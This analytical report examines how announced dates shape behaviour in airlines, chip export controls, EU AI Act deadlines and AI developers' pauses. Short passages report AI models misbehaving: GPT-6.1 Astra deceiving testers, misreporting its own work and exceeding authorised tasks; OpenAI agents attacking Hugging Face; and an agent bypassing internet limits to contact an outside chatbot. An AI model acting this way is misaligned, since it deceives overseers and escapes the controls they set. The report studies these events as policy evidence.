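The airlines seem to have cut fares early on routes where they might still keep Southwest out, and to have waited on the announced routes, where they couldn't. If so, a firm date prompts less early action than a threat. The evidence is weak, though, because Goolsbee and Syverson had too little data to show that early fare cuts differed between the two groups of routes.

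It is also unclear how early fare cuts would keep a competitor out. There was no clear increase in seats or flights, so the airlines do not seem to have been crowding the route to deter Southwest. Planes were fuller, by about 12 per cent when Southwest opened at the second airport. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that the airlines were trying to win passengers' loyalty, for example through frequent-flyer schemes, before passengers could choose Southwest.

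An AI developer that expects a rival's model could similarly offer large customers cheap annual contracts. It can change a price in a day, as an airline can, but bringing a launch forward is harder because the model has to be nearly finished. A developer can sometimes save time by cutting safety tests short, which outsiders may not notice. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, the accompanying documents mentioned no pre-release safety tests, though Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run tests without publishing them.

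### A year of AI releases

AI companies compete for customers as airlines do, but a researcher repeating the airline study for AI would have far fewer cases. These are some of the main releases and cancellations in the year from November 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| Early December 2025 | OpenAI declares an internal "code red" |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
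| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Same week | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October |
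| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The clearest reaction is the code red that OpenAI declared in response to Gemini 3, as Transformer reported at the time. But Gemini 3 had already been released, so OpenAI wasn't reacting to an announced date. GPT-5.2 followed 23 days after Gemini 3. No developer trains and tests a frontier model in 23 days, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have been done before Gemini 3's release. The code red could still have changed when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 or how many people worked on its final stages.

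The two launches of 5 February could be a coincidence, although they look as if one company was responding to the other. If two developers each launched something 12 times a year, on working days chosen independently and at random, they would share at least one launch day in about 45 per cent of years. A response within minutes would be much harder to attribute to chance, but it would still show only that a company had a finished model ready and chose when to release it. The same applies to late September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in one week.

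Neither pair of launches shows that anyone reacted to a date announced in advance. To establish that, a researcher would need to know when each company chose its launch date and what it had heard about the other's plans by then.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. An unauthorised group got access to it the same day, according to Tech Trenches. In October, Dario Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

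That loss doesn't show that rivals changed their behaviour. If Anthropic was five months ahead and held Mythos back for four, its lead would have shrunk to one month by June even if its rivals had kept working at the same speed. Rivals reacted to the delay only if it led them to work faster, or to postpone their own models because they faced less competition. They couldn't have done either before they heard about Mythos, and Anthropic's public statement came about two months into the delay.

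Amodei's estimate is also imprecise, and he had a reason to stress how much the company lost by delaying, since a larger sacrifice shows more commitment to safety. The loss may have been mostly in sales. A developer that withholds a model from customers but keeps using it for its own research loses less of its technical lead than its release dates suggest.

Anthropic's statement in April announced a product without giving a release date. Like Circuit City's customers, businesses choosing a model that spring knew that something stronger existed but not when they could have it. Some may have put off signing a contract with another developer, but a researcher would need the developers' sales records for those months to find out.

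### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The company expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always give an accurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

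NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the new model was better in some ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. OpenAI still cancelled the release shortly before its annual developer conference, where it has often shown new products. It gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

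OpenAI's decision shows that a company with a launch planned can still look for faults and act on them. But OpenAI seems not to have made the planned October date public. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it "seems the company was gearing up" for the launch, which suggests he was inferring the plan rather than reporting an official announcement. With no public promise to break, OpenAI could cancel more easily than a company that had already told its customers when to expect the model.

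For the same reason, the cancellation can't show much about rivals. If they learned of the October plan only from reports that OpenAI had dropped it, they never had a date to prepare for. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later, when OpenAI's new model would have been on sale. Anthropic may have been taking advantage of the gap, but its shares also began trading on 19 November, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to launch products. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic has repeatedly made statements about danger around the time of launches or fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

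### Checking whether announced dates hold

A reliable record of AI release dates would log each date as soon as the developer announces it, in the developer's exact words. A list compiled afterwards will include too many famous delays and too few models that came out on time. The record also has to distinguish a firm date from a remark that a model is coming "in the next few weeks", and a full release from one limited to a few customers. GPT-6.1 Astra would belong in it only if OpenAI had publicly announced the October date beforehand.

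Prediction markets could show how far people believed each date. For example, traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a certain model is released by 31 October. A price of 60 cents means they think the chance is roughly 60 per cent. The change in price just after an announcement estimates how much it changed people's expectations, as option prices did for the Federal Reserve. If traders gave 60 per cent to each of 50 announced dates and developers met about 30, the traders judged the developers' reliability well.

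Some of these markets are small, so one confident trader can move the price. Employees who know the real date may also trade, so the price could move before the announcement and hardly change on the day.

### Target dates for capabilities

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date gives customers nothing to wait for, but rivals, researchers and investors might still act on it. For example, a rival could put more of its computing power into automating research.

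OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is a weak commitment because the company decides what counts as one, and a system that does most of a researcher's job could be judged a success or a failure. Based on the evidence about share prices, investors should give such a target little weight until the company shows specific, checkable progress towards it.

In late 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was studying how to "safely develop and deploy" AI that can improve itself. Former employees objected, according to Transformer. Steven Adler called it "terrifying", and Miles Brundage complained that AI companies hadn't explained why the extra risk was justified. OpenAI then added a footnote saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. The critics were responding to the aim, not to a date, and the footnote didn't commit OpenAI to a different research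 plan.

Rivals are working towards the same thing. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, worked inside the company from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

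These figures can't show that OpenAI's target changed Anthropic's behaviour, because METR's explanation doesn't require any reaction to OpenAI. A developer that finds that AI speeds up its research will use more of it whether or not a competitor has announced a target month. Anthropic might still have moved this fast because it wanted to get there before OpenAI's date.

Evidence of such a reaction would have to come from decisions in which the exact month matters. For example, soon after OpenAI set its target, a rival might pay extra to have a data centre ready at the end of 2027 instead of the middle of 2028. Job changes could also be evidence if more researchers moved between the companies just after the target became public, and those who moved worked mainly on automating research. Investment would be the hardest to interpret, because investors were already putting large sums into AI companies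 for many other reasons.

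## Legal deadlines and export controls in AI

AI developers choose their own release dates and can usually move them. Governments have also set deadlines for the industry, and customs records and company accounts show what buyers did before some of these deadlines, especially those in export controls.

### Chipmaking machines before January 2024

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML has about 83 per cent of the market for these machines, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, in which the US House Select Committee on the CCP investigated sales to China. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers therefore buy older deep-ultraviolet machines, the best of which can still make fairly advanced chips.

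In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to an American request to restrict these sales too. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) explains that the Dutch government published its rules on 30 June and that ASML would need a licence to export its best deep-ultraviolet models from 1 September. ASML got licences for the rest of the year, but its customers knew that this would change on 1 January 2024, according to China Services Info's *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year end* (2023). They had almost a year's notice that some restriction was coming and six months' notice of the exact date.

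Shen (2023) reported that China bought $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines from January to July 2023, 64.8 per cent more than a year earlier. This was more than ASML had expected to sell there in the whole year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023).

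In November, China imported 16 Dutch chip-making machines for $762.7 million, more than eleven times as much as it spent in November 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. In October it had imported 21 for $672.5 million. The average price rose from about $32 million to $48 million, which suggests that buyers were receiving more of the advanced models.

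| Year | ASML's machine sales to China | Share of its machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about €2.2 billion | about 14% |
| 2023 | about €6.4 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | €8.9 billion | 41% |

Many observers concluded that Chinese companies were stockpiling. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), the economist Sander Tordoir described a "buying spree" before "the drawbridge gets pulled up".

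### Machines ordered a year earlier

Import figures show when a machine arrived, which can be long after somebody decided to buy it. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders ten machines in 2022 and receives four, because ASML can't make enough for everyone. In 2023 a Korean customer postpones its order, and ASML sends the remaining six to China. Imports rise from four machines to six, even though the Chinese company hasn't changed its plans since 2022.

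Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors in October 2023 that most of the machines that went to China that year had been ordered in 2022, and that over two years Chinese customers had received fewer than half of the machines they wanted (ASML, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). Other customers were delaying purchases because the chip industry was in a downturn, so ASML could fill the Chinese orders, which the buyers had paid for in advance. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, told reporters that some third-quarter sales came from orders placed in 2021, according to AFP (2023).

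TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023) cites Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, who noted that a machine took about 18 months to arrive. Buyers must therefore have ordered the machines delivered in late 2023 around the middle of 2022, about a year before the Dutch government published its rules. Kleinhans also thought the government had approved most of the November shipments by early 2023.

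Wennink also said that only 10 to 15 per cent of the year's shipments to China were of a kind that the new restrictions would stop. On sales of €6.4 billion, that is between €0.6 billion and €1 billion. Sales had risen by about €4.2 billion since 2022, so even if all of those purchases were rushed, they would explain less than a quarter of the rise.

However, this calculation covers only machines that the known rules restricted. A chipmaker that expected further rules might also have bought unrestricted machines early. The 2022 orders may also have been a reaction to expected controls, since the United States was already pressing the Dutch government that year to restrict deep-ultraviolet sales. In that case, chipmakers rushed to order from ASML in 2022, and the machines appeared in customs records 18 months later.

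ASML has reason not to admit that customers were stockpiling, because investors would then expect sales to collapse and American politicians would have another argument for stricter controls.

A comparison with other exporters is of limited help. In the third quarter of 2023, China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold on the year, TechNode reports, while those from Japan rose by about 40 per cent and those from the United States by 20 per cent. But legal deadlines were not the only difference between the exporters, since ASML also had a long queue of unfilled Chinese orders. Hsiao found in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* that imports of all kinds of chipmaking tools from Japan grew fastest in July, when Japan's own curbs began, and in December. The July growth fits a rush to beat the deadline, but the December growth doesn't,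 because no Japanese deadline fell then.

### Sales that kept rising after the deadline

Sales of Dutch machines to China stayed high after the date passed, unlike truck sales after the 2007 emissions standard. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* that China imported 32 Dutch machines for $1.057 billion in January and February 2024. That is about $530 million a month, a quarter less than in October and November but more than three times as much as a year earlier. The average price was back to $33 million, which is consistent with China losing access to the most advanced models.

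ASML's sales to China rose by another 40 per cent in 2024. Counterpoint Research's *ASML's 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025* attributes the increase to demand for machines that make mature and mid-range chips. ASML could still sell these machines freely to most Chinese companies, so a rush before January 2024 can't explain the increase.

Later export-control deadlines might have changed chipmakers' behaviour. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older lithography models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). That rule largely replaced an American licence requirement with a Dutch one, but chipmakers who had seen several rounds of controls had good reason to expect more. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion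 with the world's five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, which the committee's leaders call stockpiling.

In October 2025, Dassen told Sterling and Vifflin that Chinese customers couldn't have been stockpiling ASML's machines because the machines were in chip factories. That rules out storing them unused, but a company can also buy a machine early and put it to work, as freight companies did with the trucks they bought before 2007. A better test would be whether the machines are running at full capacity, since a chipmaker that bought early because it expected controls would probably have more machines than it needs for a while.

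In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about a quarter of that year's sales, but the true figure was 33 per cent, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The company then forecast about 20 per cent for 2026. A lower share in 2026 wouldn't prove that Chinese buyers had stocked up earlier, because the boom in AI chips is raising sales in other countries, which can reduce China's share even if its purchases don't fall.

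Expected controls can also discourage buying. ASML said in its annual report for 2024 that uncertainty about export controls was one reason some customers had held back their spending (Sterling, 2025, *ASML says in annual report export curb worries hit customer spending*). A company that isn't sure it can get spare parts, or the rest of its production line, may put off building a factory.

The evidence supports a modest rush for the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in late 2023, on top of a much larger rise that came from old orders and growing demand. How much of that demand came from fear of later controls is still disputed.

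### When the last day comes early

The Dutch grace period ended early for a small number of Chinese customers. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had recently withdrawn part of a licence to ship two advanced models of chipmaking machine during 2023. A buyer who had planned a delivery for the last week of December would have learned to aim for November next time, so cutting grace periods short may cause earlier rushes.

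Some American restrictions apply to named companies instead of a whole country, so buyers can also act early by purchasing through a company that isn't on the list yet. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee publicly named three Chinese chipmakers as likely parts of a network run by Huawei, and the US government listed all three that December. By then all three were already among the largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. The committee says the American toolmaker Lam Research may have moved sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes between 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't accuse Lam of breaking the law.

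China has also prepared by building its own chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 per cent of the domestic market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, and a state fund recently put another $48 billion into the chip industry. Export controls probably made this more urgent, but the government had set targets for domestic lithography machines in 2015, years before the broad controls.

### Memory and the H20

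AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Reuters had reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected the restrictions. The controls took effect within weeks of the official announcement, so any rush to buy must have been mostly a response to rumours.

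A stockpile can delay the effect of a restriction for a year or more. The House Select Committee cites an estimate that Huawei could make 800,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips in 2025 by using stored memory, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. The US government expected far fewer in 2025, no more than 200,000 Ascend chips. The committee also links the stored memory to a possible breach of export controls, so it may not have come from legal purchases before the deadline.

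Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip to be weak enough to sell in China under the existing rules. Buyers got no official notice before 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. The order gave no grace period for selling the remaining stock, Nvidia's finance chief said in the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

| Nvidia's H20 business | Amount |
|---|---|
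| Sold from late January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Planned for the rest of that quarter but blocked | $2.5 billion |
| Charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| Expected loss of sales in the next quarter | about $8 billion |

The first three figures come from Nvidia's quarterly results (2025) and the last from Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). Before the rule, Chinese companies bought about $450 million of H20s per week. The blocked deliveries would have been worth nearly $1 billion per week, so orders may have been rising quickly, although a company may also just ship more at the end of a quarter.

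News outlets had reported since January that officials were considering restricting the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to hurry. But DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had also become popular that winter, and companies needed chips to run them. Either could explain rising orders. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter, which fits growing demand slightly better than stockpiling, because buyers that had already stocked up for the year would have needed fewer chips by the summer.

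By giving no notice, the US government prevented a final rush to buy but left Nvidia with the cost. A government worried about stockpiling may consider this trade-off worthwhile. Acting without notice is harder when several governments have to agree first, as they did on lithography controls.

### A rule that never took effect

The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and gave companies four months, until 15 May, to comply. The rule would have let a small group of close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the existing bans on sales to countries such as China. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

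Because no limit ever applied, any effect the rule had on buyers came from anticipation. A researcher could compare chip shipments to countries that would have faced limits, such as India and Malaysia, with shipments to exempt allies, such as Japan and Britain. If shipments to both groups rose, but those to the first group rose faster and then fell back after 13 May, that would be good evidence that buyers rushed to buy before the limits applied.

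Three things would complicate the comparison. President Trump took office five days after the rule was published, and many companies may have expected him to drop it. Nvidia couldn't make enough of its newest chips to meet demand, so buyers in Malaysia might have tried to rush and failed. And some chips that went to South-East Asia were probably meant for China, whose companies had their own reasons to hurry.

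If buyers did rush to buy chips before the deadline, they kept the extra chips and faced no restriction afterwards. A developer that rushes before a planned pause would be in the same position if the government dropped the pause.

### Models already on the European market

The duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 take effect on different dates. From 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The makers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

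A developer with a model nearly ready in July 2025 could therefore gain two years by releasing it a few days early. The release dates show little sign that the leading companies tried to do this. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August, five days after the deadline, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in time to qualify, but it was trying to catch up with its competitors and already had reason to release as soon as it could, so the date alone is weak evidence of a rush.

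The extra time to comply was probably of little use to developers. A leading model is out of date within a year, so few customers would still be using a July 2025 model when its exemption ran out, and the developer's next model would have to comply anyway. The European Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers much of the same ground, so they had already decided to do most of the work of complying.

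A product's release date may not determine which deadline applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that the same company trains further normally counts as the same model, so a developer that builds a new product on an old pretraining run may be able to claim the longer deadline without rushing its release. Outsiders seldom know which pretraining run a product came from, so launch dates alone can't fully establish whether anyone planned around the rule.

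### Preparing for a date that may move

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices were due to start a year later.

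In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay itself. The technical standards for compliance were running late, so the Commission wanted the duties to start some months after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for products. The law that the EU enacted in July 2026 dropped the link to the standards and kept the two dates.

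From November until July, a company couldn't know which date would apply. An invented example shows how it might have decided. Preparing early costs €1 million. Waiting costs €1.4 million if the old date holds, because the company then has to hurry, and €0.7 million if the date moves, because it can use the finished standards. If the old date holds with probability $p$, waiting is cheaper on average when

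$$1.4p + 0.7(1-p) < 1$$

which means when $p$ is below about 43 per cent. A company that believed the Commission in July 2025 should have started work. After the November proposal, many companies could reasonably have stopped.

A company that had already finished its preparations when the EU postponed its deadlines got less for its money than a competitor that had waited. If companies remember this, they will prepare later for the new dates, and the EU will be under more pressure to postpone them again. The delay may still be worthwhile if it leads to better standards, since companies might have had to redo work done without them.

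The delay also affects how many systems the duties will cover. As with the 2007 truck standard, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 gives companies 16 more months to sell systems under this exemption. It is more useful to companies than the exemption for general-purpose models, because a bank may keep the same loan software for many years.

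### Sixteen companies and a summit

Some outside deadlines are not legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The frameworks were to describe how the companies would measure severe risks and when they would refuse to develop or release a model. Four more companies later made the same commitment.

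About a dozen of the 20 companies had published something by the time the summit ended. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the deadline can't have caused theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February. As in the bargaining experiments, this clustering just before the deadline is good evidence that the date affected when they acted, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't otherwise have written a framework.

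Several others, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, missed the date. xAI published only a draft, on the day the summit opened, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too and published its framework in August. Nobody had the power to penalise the late companies, and they don't seem to have lost customers over it.

Counting documents is also a poor measure of their quality. A company could meet the deadline with a few vague pages, while one that needed another month to set a meaningful limit would count as late. The harder part of the promise is refusing to release a model that exceeds the limit, and each company judges for itself whether a model does.

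A California law has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks since 1 January 2026, with fines for those that don't.

### New York's law and new data centres

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties mostly apply for as long as a developer operates, so it would gain little by releasing a model in December 2026. By then, most of the companies the Act covers will have been subject to a similar Californian law for a year, so the main change left to prepare for is faster reporting, since California generally allows 15 days. Changes to a company's published safety plan in late 2026 would be better evidence that it was responding to the deadline than the timing of its releases.

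Builders of data centres have more to gain from moving early. In 2026, local governments in several American states considered or adopted temporary bans on new data centres, often because residents worried about electricity prices and water. Whether a builder can avoid a coming ban by filing for a permit depends on the state. In Washington State, a project is generally subject to the rules in force when the builder files a complete application for a building permit. In New York, a builder usually must already have the permit and have done substantial work on the site.

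Where filing an application is enough to secure the right to build, a builder needs only some drawings and a fee, so even a slight chance of a moratorium is a reason to file. If construction must have begun, the builder has to risk far more money to guard against a moratorium that may never happen. Many councils avoid this rush to file or build by adopting a moratorium that takes effect immediately, then writing permanent rules during the months it lasts.

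A jump in applications could overstate how much developers plan to build, because they often propose the same data centre in several places to see which can supply electricity first, and most of those proposals are never built. To detect a rush ahead of a moratorium, a researcher would have to remove the duplicates and compare counties that were debating one with similar counties that weren't.

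## Announced pauses in AI development

No government has ordered a frontier developer to stop training, so every pause in frontier AI so far has been the developer's own choice. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have announced a future start date for a pause.

### A record of the pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked all developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if developers didn't quickly agree to one. No developer stopped. The other pauses in the table date from 2026.

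| Pause | When outsiders heard of it | When it began | When it was due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt proposed in the open letter | March 2023 | Never | At least six months after it began |
| OpenAI's halt to some reinforcement learning | 18 August 2026 | Before the announcement | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's halt to work on its most capable models | About 25 September 2026 | At about the same time | When OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
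| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | 26 October 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 or later |

The letter can't be used to test whether expecting a pause causes a rush, because its signatories wanted the halt to start immediately and developers had little reason to expect it to happen. In the months that followed, an observer could also easily have mistaken an ordinary gap in training for a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so it may just have been between models. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had set up his own AI company that March.

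OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. It followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the pause only after it had begun, so no rival could have sped up or delayed work in anticipation. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In the ten days before then, rivals knew about the hold but not how long it would last.

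On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Rivals again had no notice, and only OpenAI could tell when the condition for resuming had been met.

### What Anthropic told investors and what it told everyone else

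Anthropic's delay is the only pause in the table that outsiders could have heard about before it began. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote in its October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Amodei specified the months of the delay in his essay of 30 November.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
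| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Timing | A recent decision | From November to January |
| Main reason | Protecting the model's weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Cost | Slower progress than competitors and possibly less revenue | A substantial loss of time in a close race |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone who steals them has the model. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.

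The two accounts are compatible, but a rival could have learned different things from each. From the prospectus, a rival could tell that Anthropic's next model would be late, but not when its training had been due to start. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) described a pause after which training would continue. Amodei later said the run had not been due to start until November, so a pause in October could not have interrupted it.

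Even the essay doesn't specify how long the delay will last. It would be six weeks if Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November and waits until 1 January, but thirteen weeks if it had planned to start on 1 November and waits until the end of January.

The prospectus gave rivals between six and 35 days' notice, depending on the original start date. They had little reason to rush in that time, because the delay restricted only Anthropic. They might have had a reason to wait, but they could not have benefited in November, because a model that begins pretraining then goes on sale months later. A rival that wanted to use the gap would aim for the weeks in 2027 when the delayed model would otherwise have been new, so any evidence of waiting should appear in that year's launches.

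The prospectus also gave rivals a reason to expect a short delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the industry did. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this can still pause for six weeks to work on security, particularly if the result could otherwise be stolen, but it will want to resume soon.

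### Whether January is a date that anyone can check

Anthropic's January date scores poorly on the credibility checklist. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the company "will extend the delay" if it isn't satisfied with its progress, which makes the date closer to a forecast than a promise. Many Australians mistook a similar forecast by their central bank for a promise.

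Outsiders also can't check when the delay began, because no public schedule gave the November date and they won't see the run start in January. A developer that had always planned to start in January could announce a delay from November and look the same as one that had really delayed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

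Another commenter replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Anthropic could also be liable for a false statement in a prospectus, which is why Tech Trenches, a severe critic of the company, believes it did delay something. These risks make an entirely invented delay unlikely, but they don't establish how firm the November plan was. Companies often miss their own schedules, and a team already running a month late could describe part of the delay as caution.

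An outside evaluator could settle much of this by comparing the training schedules from before and after the decision. METR was working inside Anthropic from August until three days after the prospectus appeared, so such a check was at least possible. To confirm the end of the delay, an evaluator would also need to see when the large run started and how the chips were used until then.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides delaying the model, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving people off pretraining is more persuasive evidence of a slowdown than a press release, because they can't do both jobs. But better security also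 protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so a company with no interest in slowing down would take many of the same steps.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. The rise suggests that investors did not immediately punish the company for announcing a delay. It doesn't measure what they thought of the essay, though, because they had known about a delay for five weeks and funds that track a share index had to buy the stock that day.

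### How much time the delay buys

Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its researchers continue smaller experiments. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days, and during a 42-day delay the researchers find a method that needs 20 per cent less computing. The run then takes 72 days and finishes 24 days late, so the method recovers 18 of the 42 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, the timing that matters most to him. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, models how AI might speed up AI research. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

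A waiting period does more in the model. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic says it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
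|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies again to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even these repeated waits hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, since a developer can keep using the previous model for research during each wait.

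The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on how quickly AI speeds up research, which nobody knows. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, whereas Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several small ones, unless the regulator added them together.

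Lifland and Häggström both want a much more drastic slowdown, so neither is neutral. But Lifland's numbers suggest that a measure short of a complete halt can be worth having, since he finds a two-week wait "non-negligible" if a developer keeps to it throughout.

### Anthropic's changing promise

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its safety policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Under the new policy, it would consider holding back only if it had a significant lead.

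Anthropic's old pledge depended on a condition, and the company withdrew it without having announced that the condition had been met. A rival that had planned around the pledge would have had to make new plans. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run although no pledge required it to. If the delay is real, anyone who had used the written policy to predict the company's conduct would have been wrong in November.

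In June, Anthropic called for giving developers a way to pause together and confirm that the others had stopped. It said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

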